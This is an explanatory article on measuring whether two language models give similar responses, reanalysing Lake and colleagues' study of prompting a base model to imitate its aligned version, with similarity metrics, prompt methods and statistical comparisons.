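# Measuring whether two language models give similar responses

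## Base models, aligned models and what it means for two models to behave alike

A large language model is a program that continues text. One branch of model evaluation compares two such models by their responses to the same prompts. A developer may want to know what a stage of training changed, and a researcher may want to know whether models from rival companies are growing more alike. Developers make a chatbot in two steps. They train a network to predict text, which gives a base model, and then train it further to act as an assistant, which gives an aligned model. Much of the interest in comparing responses comes from the claim by Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, that a base model with the right prompt gives responses as similar to the aligned model's as the aligned model's responses are to each other. If that is right, the second step may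 add little. But "similar" can mean several things, and separating them requires knowing how a model produces a response.

### From tokens to a distribution over responses

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text by sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, computes a new distribution and draws again, until it draws a special token that marks the end.

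The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the same example "the" has probability 0.77 once "all" is in place, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of $N$ tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. The network first computes a score $u_i$ for each token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with

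$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the example has the probabilities given above. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. A high temperature does the opposite: at 10 the four words come out almost equally likely. Temperature 0 means, by convention, that the software always takes the most probable token.

A model often gives different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to one of Alibaba's Qwen models at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different responses, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight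 in "New York City". The responses differed because a server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can slightly change a sum, and that can change which token ranks highest. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

Comparing two language models means comparing their distributions over responses. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) define a model this way in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, as a mapping from a prompt to a probability distribution. Asking each of two models a question once and getting different answers shows very little, because one model asked twice may also give different answers. The full distribution is too large to write out, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{450}$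 possible responses of 100 tokens. Every method of comparison therefore relies on samples or on the next-token probabilities along particular texts.

### What further training changes

A base model is a network that has been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. Jurafsky and Martin divide later training into two stages. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, they use pairs of responses in which people have marked one as better, and adjust the model to make the better kind more probable. Here, an aligned model is one that has gone through at least one of these stages.

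Further training most visibly narrows the distribution. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. (A branching factor of 4 means as much uncertainty as an even choice among four tokens.) In Meta's Llama models, they found that the branching factor was two to five times lower overall in aligned versions than in base versions. The drop can be much larger at the start of a response, for instance from 12 to 1.2. A base model's branching factor also fell when they began its response with a few words in the style of an aligned model, which suggests that the base model already contained these low-branching continuations.

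That suggestion belongs to a larger idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Its standard wording comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023): a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Zhou, Liu and colleagues inferred that a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant, and tested this by training a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 prompts and responses. Crowd workers compared its responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models. In 43% of cases, they rated its response as good as GPT-4's or better.

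The LIMA result is evidence about quality, and two responses can please a reader equally but have little in common. It therefore leaves open whether a base model already contains an aligned model's behavior. Finding that the two models' responses are similar would help answer this. If a prompt alone, with no change to the network, makes the base model give the same responses as the aligned model, then the base model presumably already contained the "subdistribution".

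However, the hypothesis has always been vague. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody has clearly defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", so supporters and critics have been arguing about different things. They restate the hypothesis as the claim that, given a pretrained model, a very short program is enough to reach a high score on many hard tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) brought the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% accuracy, while none of the pretrained models they tested reached 30% unaided. But getting the best performance from a pretrained model took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes, whereas after further training about a kilobyte was enough. The restatement is more precise,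 but it concerns only task scores, so a base model could satisfy it and still write nothing like an aligned model.

### Three meanings of "alike"

A researcher who says that a base model and an aligned model behave alike could mean any of the following.

- **Same distribution.** Both models give every possible response the same probability. No test on the responses, however large the sample, could then tell the models apart.
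- **Typical match.** A response drawn at random from the base model is, on average, as similar to the aligned model's responses as those are to each other. In other words, the cross-similarity (the average between the two models) is at least as high as the aligned model's self-similarity (the average between two of its own responses to one prompt).
- **Best match.** Some response from the base model, under some prompt, comes close to a response from the aligned model.

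A toy example shows how much base and aligned models differ. The prompt is "How do I keep bread fresh?", and only three responses are possible. One is another question, because a base model continues text the way a web page would, and a web page that contains one household question often contains more.

| Response | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep it in a paper bag." | 0.8 | 0.3 |
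| "Keep it in the freezer." | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "How do I keep cheese fresh?" | 0 | 0.6 |

The aligned model answers "paper bag" with probability 0.8 and "freezer" with probability 0.2, while the base model gives these answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. We set the similarity of two responses to 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are not. The models' distributions differ, and their typical responses don't match either. Two responses from the aligned model agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but one response from each model agree with probability only 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26. Suppose we draw five responses from the base model and keep the one closest to a single response from the aligned model. If the aligned model answered "paper bag", at least one of the five matches with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. If it answered "freezer", the probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. Weighted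 by how often the aligned model gives each answer, the average best-of-five similarity is 0.75. This is higher than the 0.68 for two responses from the aligned model, even though the base model fails to answer the question more than half the time.

Two models can also match typically without having the same distribution. Suppose that a different prompt makes the base model answer "paper bag" every time. The cross-similarity is then 0.8, well above the aligned model's self-similarity of 0.68, even though the base model never answers "freezer". Models with the same distribution must match typically, and models that match typically must also match on the best of several responses, because the best does at least as well as the average. Neither implication holds in reverse.

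A further weakness of best match is that it is always true if there are no limits on the number of samples or the choice of prompt. The exponential in the formula for $p_i$ is never zero, so a base model sampled for long enough will eventually produce any text. And if the researcher is free to choose the prompt, it can contain the answer, and the base model need only copy it. A best-match claim is therefore informative only if the researcher also reports the number of attempts and what the prompt contained.

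Real models behave much like the toy example. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) gave two families of open models 15 random-choice tasks, such as naming a random digit from 0 to 9. They worded each task 100 ways and collected 2,000 valid answers per wording. The base models' answers depended heavily on the wording. In the digit task, one wording produced a clear peak at 7 and another a strong tendency toward 1. After instruction tuning, all 100 wordings gave nearly the same distribution. That distribution closely matched the base model's distribution under one of the wordings, which the researchers found by searching all 100 for the closest match.

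Matching a whole distribution is more impressive than matching a single response by luck. But the prompt was selected because it produced a match, and other wordings of the same request give quite different distributions. The match also seems to depend on the small number of possible answers. For more open tasks, such as naming a random color or finding a one-word metaphor for time, none of the 100 wordings produced a usable match.

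### Why a similarity score needs a reference level

Responses are rarely identical outside toy examples, so researchers use graded scores, commonly Jaccard similarity and embedding similarity. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either text. Embedding similarity uses a separate model to turn each text into a vector, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Scores from the two measures are not comparable, even though both have a maximum of 1.

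A similarity score is meaningful only against a reference level. The two usual reference levels are the similarity between two responses from one model to the same prompt and the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts. Lake and colleagues found that two responses from the aligned model Llama 2 Chat to the same open question have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.34, so 0.34 is a high Jaccard score for long answers to such questions. It would be a remarkably low embedding similarity, since in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), responses to mismatched moral scenarios, which differed in subject and in the moral principle at stake, had an average cosine of 0.61.

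Self-similarity, the average similarity between a model's own responses to the same prompt, is the usual upper reference. These responses can differ only through sampling, so self-similarity shows how much difference sampling alone produces. Rauba and colleagues' method compares the similarities of pairs within a model's own responses with those of pairs that take one response from each of the two sets. The cross-set similarities are easy to misread on their own because they partly reflect the variation within each model's responses. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) point out in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* that the average distance between single responses differs from the distance between the two models' averages unless each model's responses hardly vary. The base model in the toy example would score only 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.46 against an exact copy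 of itself.

The choice of reference model therefore matters. On the open questions where Llama 2 Chat had a self-similarity of 0.34, the Llama 2 base model with a plain prompt had 0.11. A cross-similarity of 0.2 would be nearly twice the base model's self-similarity but only a little over half of the chat model's. Sampling settings matter too. If each toy answer were a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the aligned model's self-similarity from 0.68 to 0.89 without any change to the model. Cross-similarity can also exceed self-similarity, as it did for the base model that always answered "paper bag".

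The lower reference is the similarity between unrelated responses, which a researcher can estimate by pairing responses to different prompts. Two texts get this score just for sharing general features, such as being English prose in the style of a chatbot. In the moral-scenario study, it averaged 0.61 across eight models, ranging from 0.57 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 0.69 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. With both references, a researcher can at least place a score between them. If unrelated responses score 0.61 and the aligned model's own responses score 0.90 with each other, a cross-similarity of 0.80 is about two thirds of the way from the lower reference to the upper.

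## An experiment in making a base model imitate an aligned one

The claim that a prompted base model can match an aligned one comes from a study that Lake and colleagues presented at NAACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference. They first asked whether an aligned model leaves out useful things that its base model would have said. They found little sign of this, so they then asked whether the aligned model says anything that a prompt could not get the base model to say.

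### Models, questions and sampling

The study used two pairs of small open models from 2023, each model with about 7 billion parameters. One pair was Llama 2 and its aligned version, Llama 2 Chat, and the other was Mistral 7B and its aligned version, Mistral Instruct. The Mistral base model is version 0.1 but the aligned model is version 0.2, so differences between them may reflect more than alignment. The study's main results come from the Llama 2 pair, which doesn't have this problem. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared the same Mistral Instruct with a version 0.2 base model.

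Lake and colleagues wanted questions with many good answers, and used two sets. ConflictingQA has 434 short questions on controversial topics, such as "Is the Gender Wage Gap a Myth?" Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) created it for *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions in fields from pharmacology to philosophy, and paired them with web pages that gave conflicting answers. Lake and colleagues used only the questions. The other set, LIMA-OE (for "open-ended"), has 50 questions from the LIMA data, such as "Why can parrots talk?" and "How can I improve my time management skills?" Zhou and colleagues collected part of the LIMA data from Reddit and wrote part of it themselves. Lake and colleagues removed coding, rewriting and summarization tasks by hand, because those have a narrow range of good answers.

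For each question they drew five responses from each model at temperature 0.5, with a mild penalty on repeated tokens, and cut off any response at 768 tokens. A temperature of 0.5 is fairly favorable to the base model. Zhao and colleagues found that the quality of a base model's responses depends heavily on temperature, and that even a base model with a good prompt does worse at temperature 1, whereas an aligned model does about equally well at every temperature.

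### Counting shared words

The study's main measure is Jaccard similarity on word stems. Before comparing two responses, the software splits each into words and removes stop words, which are very common words such as "the", "in" and "not". It then cuts the remaining words down to their stems, so that "store" and "stored" count as the same word. Each response becomes a set of distinct stems, and the similarity of two sets $A$ and $B$ is

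$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of stems in both divided by the number in either.

After stemming and the removal of stop words, "Store the bread in a paper bag" becomes {store, bread, paper, bag} and "Bread stored in bags keeps longer" becomes {bread, store, bag, keep, longer}. They share three of six distinct stems, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.5. Without this preparation, they would share only "bread" and "in" out of eleven distinct words, for a score of 0.18. Jaccard scores are therefore not comparable between studies that prepare the text differently.

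The measure ignores word order, repetition and most grammar. "Do not store the bread in a paper bag" reduces to the same four stems as the first sentence, because "do" and "not" are stop words, so the two score 1 even though they give opposite advice. Length also has a large effect. If one response has 20 distinct stems and the other has 200, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even if the long response contains every word of the short one. When asked whether Pluto is a planet, the Llama 2 base model with no examples wrote only "Pluto is NOT a planet." Llama 2 Chat gave the same answer in several paragraphs, and the two responses scored 0.02.

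Lake and colleagues built two scores from this measure. The first, which they call Self-Sim, is a model's self-similarity. Five responses $y_1, \ldots, y_5$ to one question form ten pairs, and the score is the average over the pairs:

$$\text{Self-Sim} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i<j} J(y_i, y_j).$$

The second, Max-Sim, is a best-of-five similarity. It takes one response $y^*$ from the aligned model and five from the base model, and keeps only the highest of the five scores:

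$$\text{Max-Sim} = \max_{1 \le i \le 5} J(y_i, y^*).$$

Both are then averaged over all the questions in a set.

The researchers chose the maximum because they expected even a well-prompted base model to vary more than an aligned one, and they wanted to know whether some of its samples come close. They used the aligned model's self-similarity as the reference level because its responses to the same question presumably differ only mildly in content. They reasoned that the base model has come "close enough" if its best response is as close to an aligned response as a second aligned response would be. The claim is therefore only about the best match, and it compares a maximum with an average.

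### Where the variety goes

The first half of the study is about how further training narrows a model's responses. On ConflictingQA, self-similarity was 0.17 for the Llama 2 base model and 0.36 for Llama 2 Chat. GPT-4 scored the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.21 for the base model to 4.78 for the chat model. The chat model's responses were also about eleven times as long.

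Lake and colleagues argue that most of the lost variety is no real loss. They open with the question "What medicine should I take when I get a cold?" One response from the base model recommended acetaminophen or ibuprofen, another recommended a hot bath, fluids and rest, and a third warned against antibiotics. A fourth was a fragment of computer data listing doses. A single response from the aligned model listed several types of medicine, recommended fluids and rest, and explained that antibiotics don't work on viruses. It covered most of the advice in the useful base responses and left out the data fragment.

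To check this on all of LIMA-OE, they compared each aligned response with five base responses and measured how much of each base response's content the aligned one covered. They used two measures, Jaccard similarity and a GPT-4 rating of how much information in the base response was missing from the aligned one. By both measures, the base responses with the most uncovered content tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones were mostly covered. The GPT-4 rating is the better evidence because Jaccard similarity also falls when the aligned response adds material. A short base response therefore gets a low "coverage" score even if the aligned response repeats all of it.

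They also had GPT-4 sort the responses to ConflictingQA by whether they answered "yes", "no", "both" or something else. The base model mostly took one side. Llama 2 Chat presented both much more often, and did so more consistently across its five responses. The terms for this shift in the study's title come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model has Overton pluralism if a single response covers the range of reasonable views, and distributional pluralism if its responses represent the views of a population. Lake and colleagues use "distributional pluralism" a little more loosely, to mean diverse information spread across samples. In their account, alignment reduces it and increases Overton pluralism.

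Newer models show the same narrowing, and some of it is harder to attribute to the removal of noise. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, with ten responses to each, grouped by shared word pairs. It reports an average of 9.26 groups per question for the base model and 3.58 for the tuned one. Inspection of the base model's responses suggested that they were meaningful and differed in substance.

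Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much of the narrowing comes from removing mistakes. They compared the variety among all of a model's outputs with the variety among the correct ones, using the Olmo 3 models and tasks with checkable answers. If further training only removed errors, the correct outputs would stay as varied as before. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 38% of the drop in variety remained among correct outputs. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83.4% remained.

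These tasks differ from the open questions that Lake and colleagues used. Their explanation may well hold for questions that ask for information or advice, but it fits fiction badly, because a story cannot absorb several other stories the way a long answer about colds can absorb several short ones. Karouzos and colleagues found that a GPT judge preferred stories by two aligned Olmo models to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The average embedding distance between stories written to the same prompt, however, fell from 0.54 to about 0.20.

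### Prompts from weakest to strongest

If an aligned response is a filtered and merged version of what the base model already says, a good enough prompt might produce it without training. Lake and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to say a model has a capacity if a prompt can consistently bring it out. They call the aligned model the teacher and test seven ways of prompting the base model to imitate it. The weakest is a template with only headings for the question and the answer.

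*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced the next prompt, URIAL, to make base models behave like assistants. The prompt begins with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three questions with carefully written answers. These examples stay the same whatever the user asks. The questions are about types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the last is a polite refusal. The answers open with a greeting, use a numbered list where that suits the question, and end on a friendly note. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long. It works because the most likely continuation of a document with three such answers is a fourth in the same style.

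Lin and colleagues found the prompt very effective. They had GPT models rate responses from 1 to 5 on several aspects of quality. The Llama 2 7B base model averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of Llama 2 Chat. Mistral 7B with URIAL scored 4.63, above the 4.44 of Mistral Instruct.

URIAL did less well in later tests by Zhao and colleagues, who used it with nine base models on MT-Bench, a set of questions with follow-ups whose answers are scored out of 10. All nine had a lower average than their aligned versions. Llama 2 7B scored 4.83 with URIAL, while its aligned version scored 6.53. For the newer Llama 3 70B, the scores were 6.40 and 8.74. Most of the gap for Llama 3 70B came from the follow-ups, where the scores were 5.09 and 8.51, perhaps because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. Lake and colleagues tested only single questions, where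 URIAL does best.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the examples in the prompt to see what the base model learns from them. On first questions, Mistral 7B scored 6.52 with no examples, 6.99 with URIAL's three, and 6.94 with only the answers from those examples. When they paired each question with the answer to a different one, the score fell to 5.04. The base model seems to learn mostly the style of a good answer from the examples, though it does worse with mismatched examples than with none.

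URIAL's examples show how a person thinks an assistant should write, which may differ from how Llama 2 Chat writes. So the next prompt keeps URIAL's three questions but replaces the human-written answers with the teacher's own. Three further prompts use other questions from the same test set, again with the teacher's answers:

- **Random examples.** The software picks three other questions at random.
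- **Similar questions.** It picks the three questions closest in meaning to the one being asked, according to an embedding model.
- **Similar answers.** It picks the three questions whose answers from the teacher are closest to the teacher's answer to the one being asked. Lake and colleagues call this an "oracle" prompt, since it relies on knowing the answer that the base model is supposed to imitate.

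The strongest prompt gives the base model a hint about content: a summary of the teacher's answer, written by GPT-4 in two or three sentences. The summary must include all the details "needed for someone to write a similar answer" but no direct quotes. The prompt shows URIAL's three questions, each with a summary and the teacher's full answer, followed by the new question and its summary. The base model then has to write the full answer.

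A summary of this kind can reveal much of the teacher's answer. In the renewable-energy example, the answer is a list of ten energy sources, and the summary names all ten in the same order. The base model then only has to expand an outline in the teacher's style, which is easier than answering the question. The summary also supplies many of the content words that Jaccard similarity counts.

### How close the imitation came

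For Llama 2, the best-of-five similarity to the teacher rose with the strength of the prompt, though not at every step.

| Prompt for the Llama 2 base model | ConflictingQA | LIMA-OE |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Human-written examples (URIAL) | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Teacher's answers to URIAL's questions | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Teacher's answers, random questions | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Teacher's answers, similar questions | 0.27 | 0.28 |
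| Teacher's answers, chosen by similar answers | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Content hints | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| *Reference: self-similarity of Llama 2 Chat* | *0.36* | *0.34* |

With content hints, the base model scored 0.33 on LIMA-OE, where the teacher's self-similarity was 0.34, and 0.31 on ConflictingQA, where it was 0.36. Lake and colleagues describe the first score as nearly equivalent to the teacher's self-similarity and the second as only slightly smaller. The Mistral base model scored 0.35 with hints on both sets, which equaled Mistral Instruct's self-similarity on ConflictingQA (0.35) and exceeded it on LIMA-OE (0.29).

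The first three examples brought the biggest gain, no matter who wrote them. Part of that gain must have come from length, since the base model's unprompted answers to ConflictingQA were far too short to score well against the teacher's. Choosing examples carefully made almost no difference. The researchers write that choosing examples to suit each question raised similarity further, but Llama 2's average scores were no higher than with random examples. Only the hints clearly improved similarity again, by about 0.04 on each set. Without them, the base model never scored above 0.29.

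Lake and colleagues printed some responses because it is hard to know what a Jaccard score of 0.33 looks like. For the Pluto question, they describe one response as close to the teacher's in both content and format. It scored 0.45 and came from the prompt with similar questions. It covers the discovery in 1930, the reclassification in 2006 and the three criteria for a planet, and explains which one Pluto fails. They take this as evidence that scores in the range they observed are high enough to count as imitation. But 0.45 is well above the averages in the table. The response to the same question from the human-written URIAL prompt scored 0.34, about the same as the headline average, and the researchers present it as a weaker match. The response with a content hint scored 0.33.

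Another example shows that two responses can score high and still disagree. The question was "Does the entropy of the universe always increase?" With a content hint, the base model scored 0.50, the highest of the four prompts shown. Its answer began with "Yes" and held that view throughout. The teacher contradicted itself, first stating that the universe's entropy will always increase and then concluding that it "does not necessarily always increase". The two responses reach different conclusions but share half their vocabulary, including the second law of thermodynamics, isolated systems and the fuel in a machine.

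Lake and colleagues also checked the word counts by asking GPT-4 to compare responses from the strongest method with the teacher's. GPT-4 gave 0 for little match, 1 for matching content in a different format, and 2 for a match in both. Over 30 questions from each set, the average was 1.73 on LIMA-OE and 1.40 on ConflictingQA. If GPT-4 rated one response per question, at least 22 of the 30 on LIMA-OE must have received the top score, but possibly as few as 12 on ConflictingQA. The researchers also read the responses and reached a similar conclusion. They found that responses on LIMA-OE very often matched the teacher's style and content, while those on ConflictingQA strayed from the style more often.

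These ratings are encouraging for the claim, since they don't depend on counting words. But they are rather coarse, because GPT-4's instructions were mainly about structure, such as whether both responses begin with "yes" and then list similar points. The study also gives no rating for pairs of responses from the teacher, Llama 2 Chat, so there is no baseline for the 1.73. Those pairs might average 1.9 or 1.6.

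Even with hints, the base model's responses were worse than the teacher's. GPT-4 scored both from 1 to 5 on five aspects of quality, using Lin and colleagues' method.

| Aspect | ConflictingQA: base with hints | ConflictingQA: Llama 2 Chat | LIMA-OE: base with hints | LIMA-OE: Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.38 | 4.78 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Clarity | 4.81 | 4.94 | 4.82 | 5.00 |
| Factuality | 4.09 | 4.26 | 4.70 | 4.62 |
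| Depth | 3.99 | 4.48 | 4.10 | 4.72 |
| Engagement | 3.76 | 3.88 | 3.96 | 4.30 |

The base model scored higher than the aligned model only on factuality, and only on LIMA-OE. The largest gap on both sets was in depth, which is consistent with the base model's responses being about a quarter shorter. Still, prompting closed most of the gap between the models. With no examples, the base model scored 2.21 for helpfulness on ConflictingQA and 3.08 on LIMA-OE.

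The researchers note that quality improved along with similarity to the teacher. This holds for the broad trend from no examples to many, but among the highest-scoring methods the two did not always rise together. On LIMA-OE, examples with similar questions gave a helpfulness score of 4.74, compared with 4.60 for hints, even though the hints matched the teacher's wording more closely.

### The researchers' conclusion and its limits

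Lake and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods "capture but do not extend the useful subset of assistant-like base LLM behavior". They present this as further support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. They also suggest that a developer could try out or personalize an assistant by changing a prompt, without any training.

The paper's wording is sometimes stronger than its test supports. The conclusion describes the prompted base model's outputs as "distributionally very similar" to the aligned model's, which suggests that the whole range of responses matches. But the main scores use only the best of five responses. They show that the base model can produce a response that shares about as many words with the aligned model's as the aligned model's own responses share with each other on average, at least when the base model is given a summary of the aligned model's answer.

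The paper lists several limits. Both question sets are in English, and answering questions is a small part of what people use language models for. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers say that much larger models, or models with more alignment training, might behave differently. They call word overlap and GPT-4's judgments imperfect measures of similarity, but could not find a better representation of meaning that they could extract reliably. They also warn against reading the first half of the study as proof that aligned models treat diverse viewpoints well, because comparing a base model with its aligned version cannot detect a perspective that is missing from both.

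## What the experiment shows when like is compared with like

The headline result compares the base model's best response of five with an average for the aligned model. Taking the maximum raises the base model's score without changing its responses, which may explain part of the match. In an appendix, Lake and colleagues also report the base model's average similarity to the teacher, which allows a fairer comparison. They don't make that comparison, so the calculations below are new and use their published figures, which are rounded to two decimals.

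### Average against average

Suppose five responses score 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.31 against a reference response. The average is 0.25 but the best is 0.31. The best score is higher than the average whenever the scores differ, and the difference grows with the number of responses. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of five is on average $1.16\sigma$ above the mean, the best of ten $1.54\sigma$, and the best of a hundred $2.51\sigma$.

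The table below compares the base models, given content hints (the strongest prompt in the study), with their teachers. The last column is an estimate.

| Models and questions | Base with hints, average | Teacher, average | Base with hints, best of five | Teacher, best of five (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, ConflictingQA | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2, LIMA-OE | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
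| Mistral, ConflictingQA | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Mistral, LIMA-OE | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

In three of the four cases, the base model's typical response is less similar to the teacher's than a second response from the teacher would be. The gap is widest for Llama 2 on ConflictingQA, where the base model's response scores 0.25 and a second teacher response scores 0.36. If two responses have the same number of distinct stems, they share 40% of them at a score of 0.25 and 53% at a score of 0.36.

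Comparing best scores with best scores requires an estimate for the teachers, because the study gives no usable best-of-five score for them. It lists their maximum as 1.00, apparently because the reference response is one of the five and is compared with itself. (One score of 1 and four scores of 0.36 average 0.49, the mean listed for Llama 2 Chat on ConflictingQA.) But Lake and colleagues do report the lowest score among the ten pairs of teacher responses, which was 0.28 for Llama 2 Chat on ConflictingQA. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of ten is on average $1.54\sigma$ below the mean, so $\sigma$ is about (0.36 − 0.28)/1.54, or 0.052. That puts the best of five at about 0.36 + 1.16 × 0.052 = 0.42. This estimate is rough and could easily be off by 0.02, since the ten pairs overlap and the inputs are rounded. But an increase of this size is plausible, because the hinted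 base models' best-of-five scores exceed their averages by 0.04 to 0.06.

The near match in the headline also depends on taking five samples, because the best score tends to rise with more samples even when the model and prompt stay the same. On the same bell-curve assumption, the Llama 2 base model would have needed about eight samples to match the teacher's 0.34 on LIMA-OE, and about 40 to reach 0.36 on ConflictingQA. With only two samples, its best scores would have been about 0.30 on LIMA-OE and 0.28 on ConflictingQA.

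Lake and colleagues asked whether *some* of the base model's samples come close to the teacher's response. The maximum is a reasonable statistic for that question, and they report both the number of attempts and the contents of the prompt. But for Llama 2, the maximum supports only a claim about the best match, not about a typical one. A person who asks the prompted base model a question once will get a typical response, and won't have the teacher's answer needed to pick the best of five.

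In the one clear exception, Mistral on LIMA-OE, the base model's responses with hints had a self-similarity of 0.38, well above Mistral Instruct's 0.29. This is probably because the hints make all five base responses expand one summary, while the teacher can answer differently each time. The base model then resembles the toy model that always answered "paper bag", which matched the typical aligned response but produced a narrower range. Average cross-similarity doesn't measure this difference in range, whereas maximum mean discrepancy, a distance used in statistical tests, also accounts for the variety within each set.

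### Two readings of "each other"

According to the study's abstract, the prompted base model's responses are as similar to aligned responses as aligned responses are "to each other". In the body of the paper, this means two responses from the same aligned model. But the phrase could also mean responses from two different aligned models, which are much less similar to each other. The study includes the figures needed to check this second comparison, because the researchers also compared Llama 2 Chat with Mistral Instruct and with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model.

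| Compared with Llama 2 Chat (average similarity) | ConflictingQA | LIMA-OE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (self-similarity) | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 base, human-written examples | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 base, Llama 2 Chat's answers as examples | 0.22–0.23 | 0.24–0.25 |
| Llama 2 base, content hints | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Mistral base, Mistral Instruct's answers as examples | 0.20–0.23 | 0.25 |

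On LIMA-OE, the two other aligned models both average 0.26. The Llama 2 base model almost reaches that level with examples from its teacher and passes it with hints. On ConflictingQA, it beats both aligned models even without hints, although differences in length probably exaggerate its lead. The pattern is similar when Mistral Instruct is the teacher. On LIMA-OE, GPT-3.5 Turbo then averages 0.26 and Llama 2 Chat 0.25, while the Mistral base model averages 0.25 with examples and 0.31 with hints.

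The claim holds on the second reading, which compares averages with averages, and it very nearly holds without any hints. On this reading, the claim is only that a suitably prompted base model shares about as many words with Llama 2 Chat as a rival company's chatbot does. That is good evidence that a prompt can turn a base model into a recognizable chatbot, but much weaker evidence that the base model contains Llama 2 Chat in particular.

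In the last row of the table, the Mistral base model was imitating Mistral Instruct, and its prompt contained nothing written by Llama 2 Chat. It still averaged 0.25 against Llama 2 Chat on LIMA-OE, as high as the Llama 2 base model scored with Llama 2 Chat's own answers as examples. On those questions, then, the scores are no evidence that Llama 2 is closer to its own aligned version than an unrelated base model is. There is slight evidence in the other direction, since the Mistral base model with examples averaged 0.25 against Mistral Instruct, while the Llama 2 base model, imitating its own teacher, averaged 0.22 to 0.23.

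Under the second reading, "as similar as two aligned models" could be an easy standard or a fairly hard one, depending on which aligned models a researcher picks. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) compared responses from 25 models with responses drawn from four others in the set, using ROUGE-1, another measure of shared words, though on a different scale from Jaccard similarity. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct scored 0.37 and Ministral 8B Instruct only 0.24. Larger models tended to give responses closer to those of the other models.

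### What the hints contribute

The hints bring the base model's score near the teacher's self-similarity, but they come from the teacher. The summary appears to describe the same response that the researchers then score the base model against. Llama 2 Chat, by contrast, writes its second response without any information about the first.

In the renewable-energy example, the summary has about 45 distinct content words, and by a hand count about three quarters of them also appear in the teacher's full answer. A base model that merely reuses the summary's words therefore gets a good part of the overlap needed for a high Jaccard score.

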